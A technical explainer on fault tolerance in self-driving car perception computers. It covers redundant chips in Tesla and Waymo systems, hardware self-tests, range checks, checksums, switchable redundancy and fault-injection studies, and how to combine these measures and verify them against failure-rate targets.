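The speaker also said that Tesla's programmers were free to share work between the chips instead, and they seem to have done so. Teslarati's *Tesla starts activating HW3’s Autopilot Dual Redundancy in latest update* reports that a hacker known as "green", who examines Tesla's software, found signs in an early update that the redundancy had become active. Electrek's *Tesla needs to come clean about HW3* (2024) reports his later finding that the second chip has also run some networks of its own since late 2023. If either chip fails,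 Tesla's Full Self-Driving software can still display what it detects but no longer drives.

This comes from outside analysis, not from Tesla, and a later update could have changed it again. If the analysis is right, HW3 can't keep driving on just one of its two computers. That is acceptable only in a supervised system, where the driver is the backup.

Tesla advertises AI4 as having two computers that run the same tasks, check each other's results and can take over from each other immediately, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla AI4 brings two parallel brains to self-driving and Optimus*. Tesla initially promised much the same for HW3. Programmers can give the second chip other work at any time, so a safety case for AI4 would have to refer to a specific software version.

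**Waymo.** Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver to fall back on, so they must keep operating after a failure. *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares the car's computer to two independent engines. Its two halves normally work as one unit, running workloads in parallel, and if one has a fault, the other takes over. Waymo does not explain how the computer detects the fault, so it is unclear whether the takeover covers silent errors or only crashes. It also does not say which tasks the remaining half drops when it works alone. The description comes from the company's blog, though it fits the requirement to keep operating.

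### Self-tests for permanent faults

A backup that does no work until the main computer fails could have been broken for years. Suppose both have a failure rate of 1,000 FIT and nothing tests the backup during 10,000 hours of driving. The chance that the backup has already failed averages 0.5% over that time, so the car loses both computers at a rate of 5 FIT. A perfect test before each one-hour drive would reduce this to 0.0005 FIT. A test that finds only 90% of faults would leave about 0.5 FIT, because the faults it misses accumulate.

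Chips have *built-in self-tests*, in which dedicated circuits feed patterns into the memory and logic and compare the responses with stored correct ones. NVIDIA's *IST* describes a test that runs when the driver switches the car on and covers more than 90% of faults, the figure NVIDIA gives for ASIL B certification. The test takes control of the entire chip, which then has to restart, so it can't run while that chip is driving the car.

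Infineon splits self-testing in one of its safety microcontrollers into two tests. The first runs at start-up and covers only the safety circuits, which contain about 8% to 10% of the chip's flip-flops. These include the circuit that compares lockstep processors, because a fault could make it always report a match. The second test covers all the logic and runs when the driver switches the car off, so nobody has to wait for it. It takes 50 milliseconds per region of the chip. Both tests aim to find 90% of stuck bits, and the chip reboots after each one.

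Some of the remaining 10% may be harmless. Faiyazi Farkhad (2026), in *Testing and Validation of a Hardware Accelerator for Tensor Core Units*, examines why stuck bits escape tests of the circuits that multiply matrices in AI chips. Some faults can't be triggered by any input, for example because a signal is wired to a fixed value. Others change a signal inside the circuit but never affect an output. A fault is harmless if no input that occurs while driving can trigger it, but the team has to show that this is why the test missed it and can't infer it from the percentage.

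Start-up tests also miss faults that occur during the drive. If a multiplier breaks at a random moment in a one-hour trip, the network will on average use it for another 30 minutes, or 36,000 frames at 20 frames per second.

*Software test libraries* can narrow this gap. They are collections of short programs that run ordinary instructions with known answers, at start-up and between the car's normal tasks. Lenka, Kumar C and colleagues, in *A Novel Approach for faster diagnostic coverage closure*, describe a library of more than 5,000 tests for a processor core. They simulated one test, which loads and stores data, with permanent faults in the part of the core that executes instructions. It detected 3,451 of the 49,101 faults (7.03%). Only 360 of these showed up as a wrong result. A watchdog timer caught the rest because the program took too long.

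The 7.03% excludes 6,347 faults with inconclusive results, and including them would lower it to 6.2%. Lenka and colleagues expect far higher coverage from the full library but did not measure it. The tests will detect some of the same faults, so adding up their percentages would overstate the total coverage. The tests are also for a general-purpose core, and a neural-network accelerator would need its own library.

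Suppose a complete test of an accelerator takes 100 milliseconds and the software runs 1 millisecond of it in each 50-millisecond frame. The full test then takes 100 frames, or five seconds, which is fast enough to find latent faults but too slow to stop a wrong steering command. To finish within the six frames allowed in the earlier braking example, the test would need almost 17 milliseconds of each frame, and there would be no time left to respond to the result.

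Some accelerators can work around a broken multiplier once a test has found it. Tedeschi and colleagues describe two such designs, FSA and HyCA, in which spare units recompute what the faulty ones should have produced. Each adds an estimated 3% to the chip's area. FSA can make a network up to 20% slower, and performance degrades in both designs once faults outnumber the spare units. Another design tests its multipliers whenever they are idle, but a network that keeps them busy would have to slow down to make time for the tests.

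### Checking against earlier frames and other sensors

Real objects seldom vanish between frames, so if the network detects a pedestrian 15 metres ahead in one frame and nobody in the next, 50 milliseconds later, the second result is probably wrong. Most driving software already tracks objects over time, which means this check takes very little computation.

Healthy detectors also lose objects, which causes false alarms. In an invented example, a detector misses each visible object in 2% of frames, and five objects are in view. At 20 frames per second, this causes two false alarms a second, or 7,200 an hour. If the software waits until an object has been missing for three frames in a row, and the misses are independent, the rate falls to about three an hour. In practice the rate would be higher, because fog or a passing lorry can hide an object for many frames in a row. Waiting also takes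 150 milliseconds, half the time available in the braking example.

The first response to an alarm can therefore be mild. The tracker can keep the missing pedestrian in its list for a few frames and predict where they have moved. If a soft error in the calculation caused the alarm, the next frame will show the pedestrian again, and the car will have kept track of them throughout. For a new object that might be a phantom, the tracker can wait for a second frame before braking hard. The two delays should differ in length. At the intersection that Nascimento and colleagues simulated, missed vehicles were more dangerous than phantoms, so it would be safer to delete objects slowly and accept new ones quickly.

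Other sensors provide an independent check on the camera network. If the network reports a clear road but the radar measures a strong echo 20 metres ahead, the software can slow the car while it runs further checks. These disagreements, too, often occur without a hardware fault. A radar echo may come from a metal drain cover, lidar can pick up spray from a wet road, and a camera may recognise a distant cyclist who is too small for radar or lidar to detect. The software should require two sensors to agree only about objects that both can normally detect at that distance and in that weather.

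Separate sensors also don't guarantee separate calculations. Waymo has designed a chip that processes lidar, radar and camera data together and passes the results to networks that combine them. If one chip handles all three, a fault in its scheduler could corrupt the results from every sensor at once. A car gets more protection from a simple radar check that runs on a different processor, even if the check only detects whether something solid is in the way.

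The software can also rerun a suspicious frame, which corrects a soft error in the arithmetic without a second computer. Repeating only uncertain images, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, keeps the average overhead down. In a car, the frame is out of date by the time the second run finishes, so processing the next image may be better. Rerunning the same frame is mainly useful for diagnosis, because the input is identical and the two runs can be compared exactly.

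Dropping the frame is even simpler, but frequent false alarms could then disrupt overtaking even when the hardware has no fault. Lost frames disrupted overtaking in the tests by Yuan and Kurdahi.

### Why persistent weight faults pass these checks

All comparisons over time assume that an error will change or go away, but a flipped bit in a weight affects every image until software reloads the weight. If the fault stops the network from recognising cyclists, a cyclist ahead will be missing from every frame, so the frames will agree. Comparing them can reveal the fault only when it first appears, and not even then if the weight was already wrong when the car started. Running the network again on the same frame uses the same weight and gives the same answer.

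Phantom objects can also persist across frames. Those that Qutub and colleagues counted as persistent appeared in at least 10 of 15 frames, so each must have appeared in at least two consecutive frames. A tracker that accepts an object after two consecutive frames would accept all of them.

Software can detect some of these errors by checking geometry. As a car approaches a parked van, the van grows in the image and moves towards one side. A detected object that keeps the same size and position in the image while the car travels 50 metres can't be a parked van. It could still be a vehicle driving ahead at the same speed, and radar would help to check for one. This method can't catch a missed cyclist, because there is no box whose motion the software could check.

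If a faulty network gives consistent answers, its output has to be checked against a source outside the network. A second computer with its own copy of the weights would probably detect a cyclist that the faulty network misses, and another sensor might too. The car can also process a stored test image periodically and compare the output, bit by bit, with the correct one. At 20 frames per second, running one test image every second would use 5% of the computing time. Each image reveals only the faults that affect its output, so the software should rotate through images with different objects and lighting.

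When a check does raise an alarm, the software can narrow down the cause in this order:

1. Run the same frame again. If the result changes, the cause was probably a soft error in the calculation, though an intermittent defect can look the same.
2. If the result stays the same, reload the weights from a protected copy and repeat the run. A change now points to a corrupted weight.
3. If it still stays the same, run the frame on the other computer with the same network. A different result suggests a permanent fault in the first computer. If the results match, the alarm was probably false, or both computers share the error.

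The car should already be slowing down or driving on the second computer by the time it reaches step 3.

### Redundancy that switches on when needed

Running everything twice wastes computation on tasks that can tolerate an occasional error. Tedeschi and colleagues designed Safe-NEureka, an accelerator that can switch redundancy on and off. They intended it for satellites, which need reliable results to avoid collisions but can accept some mistakes when sorting photographs of the Earth.

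The accelerator has a 4 × 4 grid of processing units, divided into two halves. In *performance mode*, each half works on a different part of the image. In *redundancy mode*, both halves calculate the same part, and a circuit compares their results before writing them to memory. If they differ, the accelerator recalculates that part from the start. A processor selects the mode by changing a setting while the accelerator is idle. In both modes, the controller runs in triplicate and error-correcting codes protect the connection to memory.

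The table shows the results for one convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters.

| | Original accelerator | Performance mode | Redundancy mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 20.4 microseconds | 21.4 microseconds | 38.9 microseconds |
| Energy | 4.45 microjoules | 5.0 microjoules | 9.4 microjoules |

The protected accelerator is 15% larger than the original, whereas full duplication would at least double the area. Triplicating the controller more than tripled its size, but the controller still makes up only about a tenth of the accelerator.

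Tedeschi and colleagues tested the design by simulating one temporary fault per run at gate level, with 100,000 runs for each of two types of layer. The share of faults that led to a wrong result fell from 6.5% to 7.6% in the original accelerator to between 0.20% and 0.25% in redundancy mode, a reduction of about 96%. The accelerator corrected every error it detected. Most of the remaining failures came from faults in the voters and the error-correction circuits.

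Recovery is fast because the accelerator repeats only one small part of the layer. For a layer with 3 × 3 filters and up to 32 input channels, recovery takes 330 clock cycles, or 0.66 microseconds at 500 MHz. This is negligible in a car that has 50 milliseconds for each frame.

The tests did not include permanent faults. If a unit in one half is broken, the halves will disagree after every retry, and the accelerator will keep starting over. Software would have to limit the number of attempts and then switch to a backup. Both halves also receive the same weights, so if a weight was already wrong when the memory's error-correcting code was calculated, they will produce the same wrong answer.

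In a car, software could switch modes between layers and use redundancy only for the most vulnerable layers. If those layers take up 30% of the run time, and the times in the table are typical, the whole network would take about 25% longer than in performance mode.

Switching modes according to the traffic is less attractive because the car would rely on its perception to choose the mode. If it used performance mode on an empty motorway and redundancy mode near a crossing, a fault could hide the crossing and leave the car in performance mode. The car also has the most to process in busy scenes, so its accelerator must be fast enough to meet every deadline in redundancy mode, and the car maker can't save money by fitting a smaller one. Switching would still reduce energy use on quiet roads or free capacity for less critical tasks.

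## Combining countermeasures and verifying the hardened system

Every countermeasure described so far misses some faults, so a perception computer usually needs several. Engineers can add them one at a time, measuring after each addition which dangerous faults remain.

### Choosing the mechanisms

1. Inject faults into the current design and list the dangerous ones that nothing detects or corrects. Group them by type and add up the FIT of each group.
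2. Find the mechanisms that can detect the largest group.
3. Add the one that costs least per FIT removed, counting run time, chip area, energy and false alarms.
4. Inject faults into the whole design again, including the new mechanism.
5. Repeat until the remaining failure rate is below the target. Then try removing each mechanism in turn, because a later addition may have made an earlier one unnecessary.

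The table can help with step 2.

| Fault | Error-correcting code | Range check | Checksum | Running a layer twice | Second computer | Self-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit in a stored weight | Yes, one or two per word | Large values | With sums stored earlier | No | Yes, with its own weights | No |
| Soft error in arithmetic | No | Large values | Above its threshold | Yes | Yes | No |
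| Soft error in a scheduler | No | Large values | Usually | If the runs are separate | Yes | No |
| Soft error in an activation or pooling layer | No | Large values | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Permanent fault in arithmetic | No | Large values | Above its threshold | On a different unit | Yes | Most, at the next test |
| Permanent fault in control logic | No | Few, as many values are zero | Usually | On a different unit | Yes | Most, at the next test |
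| Crash or hang | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

A second computer is the most expensive option and detects the most types of fault, but only when the fault changes the first computer's final output. A watchdog timer is a cheap way to detect computer crashes alone, although the car still needs something to take over after one.

Wan and colleagues matched protection mechanisms to faults across all of Autoware. They used software that detects sudden, implausible changes to protect perception and localisation, and duplicated hardware to protect planning and control. This combination reduced the share of injected faults that affected the final output from 46.5% to zero, compared with 24.2% when the software check was used everywhere and 11.7% when everything ran twice on the same hardware. It increased the driving computer's energy use by only 4%. Wan and colleagues conclude that the combined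 scheme can satisfy ASIL D, but a limited number of injections without a failure cannot prove this. They also injected only soft errors and assumed that codes protected the memory.

The same approach can work inside a network. *FT-Transformer* (2025) combines checksums with limits on the values a transformer computes. At an error rate of one bit in ten million, its checksums covered 92.5% of errors, while a conventional checksum covered 48%. The value limits had an average overhead of 14.3%, compared with 62.5% for duplication.

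If a fault goes undetected in step 4, the problem may be in the test rather than the mechanism. Sagar, Garg and colleagues describe a similar procedure for automotive chips in *Closing the safety Verification Loop, FMEDA-Driven Fault Simulation and Advanced Debug*. They look for test programs that never trigger the fault, paths that block its effect, and signals that nobody is observing, then improve the test and repeat it.

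Their procedure starts from a list of the chip's failure modes and the mechanism meant to catch each one. They injected only faults relevant to that list, which cut the number of faults to simulate for one block from 67,780 to 11,604. Random sampling reduced it further to 7,809, and the simulation time fell from 15 days to two. About 600 faults, or 7.7% of the sample, remained unclassified, down from 4,000. The team could not demonstrate 99% coverage if it had to count them all as undetected.

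### Measuring mechanisms together

Separate coverage figures don't show how well two mechanisms work together. In an invented example, a perception chip has 1,000 FIT of raw faults, of which 2% are dangerous. That gives 20 FIT of dangerous faults, and the target is 1 FIT. In separate tests, a range check catches 60% of these faults and a checksum catches 90%.

If the range check and the checksum work independently, the checksum catches 90% of the 8 FIT that the range check leaves. The remaining 0.8 FIT meets the target.

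However, faults that pass the range check tend to cause smaller errors, which are harder for the checksum to detect. If the checksum catches only 80% of them, 1.6 FIT remains and the design misses the target. The checksum's overall coverage could still be 90% if it caught almost 97% of the faults that the range check also catches. Given only the overall coverage of each check, the remaining rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2 FIT.

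Other mechanisms complement each other. In *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms*, presented in the 2025 chip-verification conference DVCon, Nabil, Saied and colleagues tested three software checks on a small controller that exchanges data with other chips. They injected 82 faults by forcing each of 41 signals to 0 and then to 1.

| Check | Faults detected | Expected if independent |
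|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 44.0% | – |
| Cyclic redundancy check (CRC) on the data | 48.7% | – |
| Comparing sent data with an echo | 65.0% | – |
| Timeout and CRC | 91.4% | 71.3% |
| Timeout and echo | 96.3% | 80.4% |

The pairs did better than they would have if the checks' detections were statistically independent, because the timeout catches faults that block a transfer and the other two checks catch corrupted data.

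The team therefore has to measure coverage with every mechanism switched on. In the invented example, the target requires 95% coverage. About 1,500 dangerous faults are enough to measure 96% coverage to within 1 percentage point. Since only 2% of random faults are dangerous, finding 1,500 takes about 75,000 injections into the unprotected design. The team can reuse the 1,500 dangerous faults to compare combinations of mechanisms, but the final test needs new faults, because the chosen mechanisms may catch the old ones unusually well.

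Suppose the test finds 1.6 FIT remaining, of which 1 FIT comes from activation functions and pooling layers. Running those layers twice takes little time and would leave 0.6 FIT if it caught all their errors. Removing the range check could then raise the total to as much as 1 FIT, so the team might keep the check for extra margin.

### Five techniques under two fault models

Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2025) tested five software techniques on five small image classifiers in *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs*. Two were range checks, Ranger and Adaptive Clipper. Adaptive Clipper retrains the network with bounded activations. Swap ReLU6 caps activations at 6 and changes the layer order, as in DieHardNet. The other two were a median filter, which replaces each value with the middle one of three neighbours, and triplication with a majority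 vote.

The researchers injected two kinds of faults in software. The first flips a bit in a stored weight. The second flips bits in small tiles of a layer's output to imitate a permanent fault in a GPU's arithmetic units. The researchers took the range of tile-error rates from more detailed tests at the level of machine instructions.

The table shows how much of its fault-free accuracy each network lost. The weight flips are in the top exponent bit, and the tile errors are at the highest rate tested.

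| Technique | ResNet18, weight | ResNet18, tiles | SqueezeNet, weight | SqueezeNet, tiles | MnasNet, weight | MnasNet, tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 18.9% | 42.1% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 51.8% |
| Ranger | 24.8% | 9.8% | 24.7% | 13.1% | 38.9% | 52.9% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 24.2% | 11.3% | 20.6% | 8.5% | 41.6% | 53.9% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 50.0% | 8.4% | 41.6% | 36.8% | – | – |
| Median filter | 15.5% | 26.8% | – | – | – | – |
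| Triplication | 0% | 11.9% | 0% | 37.4% | 0% | 40.1% |

The range checks kept their benefit best. They roughly halved the loss from tile errors on ResNet18 and reduced it by about two-thirds or more on SqueezeNet, but did not reduce it on MnasNet. Their overhead, estimated by counting operations, was between 0.3% and 7.5%.

Triplication corrected every weight flip, because each flip affected only one of the three copies. It was much less effective against tile errors and barely helped against them on SqueezeNet, despite an overhead of about 200%. These errors may have affected several copies, or the result after the vote.

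The median filter more than halved ResNet18's loss from weight flips but increased its loss from tile errors. Entries are missing for networks that did not reach acceptable accuracy after training with the technique.

Tile errors reduce ResNet18's accuracy to about 70% with or without Swap ReLU6. Swap ReLU6 appears to be the best countermeasure because it shows the smallest accuracy drop, but it had already lowered the network's fault-free accuracy from 85.7% to 77.0%. Comparing final accuracy instead of the drop avoids this problem.

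The abstract reports that range checks improved mitigation by up to 58.23%. That figure comes from the digit classifier LeNet, where Adaptive Clipper raised the share of faults with no effect on the output by 58.23 percentage points. Almost all of the faults that became harmless had previously caused only tolerable errors. The share of critical errors fell from 3.31% to 0.85%, a useful but much smaller change.

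The paper also gives the highest tile-error rate as 16%, but its method corrupts up to 4% of the values in up to 4% of the tiles, which is 0.16%.

In an earlier study, Esposito and colleagues imitated stuck bits in the registers and arithmetic units of a real GPU. These faults caused critical errors in up to 31% of tests and crashes or hangs in up to 47.5%. Weight flips caused critical errors in no more than 10% of tests and never caused a crash or hang. With stuck bits, the ranking of the three techniques tested changed completely, and on ResNet18 both range checks increased the share of critical errors. Imitating stuck bits took 96 hours, compared with three for software injection, but it is the safer basis for a final choice.

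### Testing NVIDIA's open accelerator

Nabil and colleagues also tested NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published. They wanted to verify safety software before a chip existed, so they ran the accelerator's design on an emulator, a machine that reproduces the behaviour of circuits. They connected the emulated accelerator to a simulated processor running Linux and NVIDIA's driver software.

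The accelerator ran ResNet18 on small everyday images while the team injected faults into signals used for convolution, pooling and activation. Software compared the results with stored correct ones as a safety mechanism. A single fault reduced accuracy by about 10%, and 32 simultaneous faults reduced it by 95%.

The single-fault result is more useful for a FIT calculation than the tests with several faults, which the paper describes as more realistic. One control fault can corrupt many signals, but 32 independent faults will almost never occur at once in a car.

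The paper also calls the 10% a detection rate. In the slides for the same talk, Makram, Nabil and colleagues say testing 1,000 faults took a day and one run of the network took 84 seconds. A thousand runs would take 23 hours, so the team apparently used only about one image per fault. A wrong answer would then count as both lost accuracy and a detected fault, which could explain why the two figures are the same.

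A test with one image may have detected only about a tenth of the faults, far below the 90% that makers of start-up self-tests aim for. Testing with more images should detect more faults. If the software compared only the final labels, comparing every output value would also help.

The method's main advantage is speed. Testing the same 1,000 faults would have taken two weeks if the processor had also been in the emulator. A team can therefore test how its software responds to faults while there is still time to change the chip.

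### Accuracy and delay

A mechanism can do more harm than the faults it prevents if it makes the network less accurate when no fault is present. In the 2025 comparison, Adaptive Clipper lowered the fault-free accuracy of the classifier MobileNetV2 from 79.0% to 74.5%. At 20 frames per second, that drop would cause almost one extra mistake every second. On SqueezeNet, the same technique raised accuracy from 77.5% to 82.5%, so a team has to measure the effect on its own network.

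Protection can also delay braking. Wan and colleagues calculated the shortest distance at which a car travelling at 5.6 metres per second (about 20 km/h) could still avoid an obstacle.

| Protection | Average delay | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 164 ms | 5.00 m |
| Combined scheme | 173 ms | 5.05 m |
| Everything run twice | 347 ms | 6.05 m |
| Saving and restoring the full state | 610 ms | 7.56 m |

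At 100 km/h, the extra 446 milliseconds in the last row would add more than 12 metres.

These are averages, but the team also needs the worst case, which includes an alarm and the response to it. Suppose a network takes 35 milliseconds per frame and its checks take three. Repeating the whole frame and its checks brings the total to 76 milliseconds, past a 50-millisecond deadline, while repeating one four-millisecond layer brings it to only 42. In Yuan and Kurdahi's driving tests, sensor data that arrived too late counted as a dropped frame. A slow correction could similarly cause the car to lose the frame being corrected.

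### False alarms and faults in the checks

A detector with good published scores can still have a high rate of false alarms. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that watches as few as two layers for unusual activations. At its best, the monitor caught about 98% of errors, and about 96% of its alarms were correct, with overhead as low as 0.3%.

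The second figure depends on how common faults are in the test. If half the test images contained a fault, these scores would mean false alarms on about 4% of healthy images. At 20 frames per second, that is roughly 2,900 false alarms an hour. Nearly every alarm in a real car would then be false.

Combining mechanisms usually increases false alarms. The earlier estimates were seven an hour for a range check and 3.6 for a checksum, so together they could cause more than ten. Requiring both checks to agree would remove most of these, but in the invented example it would also cut coverage to 54% if the checks are independent, leaving 9.2 FIT uncovered. The software could instead make a mild correction after one alarm and take stronger action only if both mechanisms raise one.

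The team also has to inject faults into the checks themselves. Suppose a range check stores an upper bound of 10 as an FP32 number. Flipping the top exponent bit makes the bound almost zero, so the check suppresses nearly every activation in the layer. Flipping the next exponent bit raises the bound to about 1.8 × 10^20, which effectively disables the check without any visible sign.

To find faults that would stop a check from catching errors, the team can inject a fault into the check and then introduce an error that it should catch. In the car, software can feed each check a known bad value at start-up and confirm that the check raises an alarm.

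New circuits also add to the raw failure rate. If the protection in the invented example adds 50 FIT, and 2% of those faults are also dangerous, they contribute 1 FIT before any check catches them, which would use up the entire target. Tedeschi and colleagues therefore drew their faults from all storage elements and logic connections in the protected accelerator.

### Responding to an alarm

The car can respond to an alarm in four main ways.

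| Response | When it helps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the layer or frame | Soft error, with time left before the deadline | A persistent fault gives the same wrong result |
| Use the last good result | One or two lost frames | The car misses someone who has just appeared |
| Slow down | Alarms continue or the cause is unclear | Unnecessary braking in traffic |
| Hand over to the driver or a second computer | The main computer is no longer reliable | The driver reacts too late, or the backup shares the fault |

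The software can apply the responses in sequence. If it has six frames before the brakes must respond, it might repeat the affected layer immediately. If the alarm continues, it could use predicted positions for two frames, then switch to the second computer and start slowing the car. In a supervised car without a second computer, it would warn the driver on the first frame after the failed repeat, because people need longer to react.

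Reusing an old result is risky for control commands. Wan and colleagues tested software that responded to sudden changes by substituting a recent average or repeating the calculation. In one program that checks driving commands, 97.3% of the protection's failures came from false alarms, in which the software treated a real change as an error. The software should not smooth out an emergency stop, which is also a sudden change.

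Stronger responses to detected faults must have fewer false alarms. If false alarms made each car brake once every 10,000 hours, a fleet of a million cars, each driven an hour a day, would brake unnecessarily 100 times a day.

The final test has to include the system's response to a fault. The team injects a fault into the complete system, measures how long the car takes to reach a safe state, and compares that time with the fault-tolerant time interval. It should repeat the test with the processor at peak load, and with a second alarm during recovery.

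### When to repeat the analysis

In *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025), a version of MobileNetV2 trained with injected faults tolerated about three times as many faults as the ordinary version. Retraining changes the weights, however, so the team has to record new activation bounds, recalculate stored checksums and repeat the vulnerability ranking.

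Quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits, can make a countermeasure useless or too weak. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) found that range checks added no protection to six 8-bit classifiers, because the 8-bit format already limits activations. *LEAN* (2026) describes a code that protects an 8-bit network but fails on a version with about three bits per weight, where almost any sign flip matters. Protecting the smaller version required other changes, which reduced accuracy by about five percentage points.

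A new compiler can weaken fault protection even if the weights stay the same. It may use different registers, merge layers so that a check can no longer read the values between them, or remove a duplicate calculation as unnecessary. It can also reorder additions, which can require different checksum thresholds. The team should at least inspect the compiled program, measure its timing and false alarms again, and repeat the instruction-level fault tests.

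A new chip requires the full procedure, since its failure rates, error patterns and timing may all differ. Even a new version of the same chip can have different circuits or built-in protection.

Better sampling makes these repeats faster. For activation faults in a small classifier, *TreeFI* reduced the measured test time by a factor of 15.5 compared with an earlier statistical method. After a minor update, a team can start by testing the known dangerous faults and a small new random sample. If coverage has fallen or a new type of failure appears, the team should run the full campaign before releasing the update.
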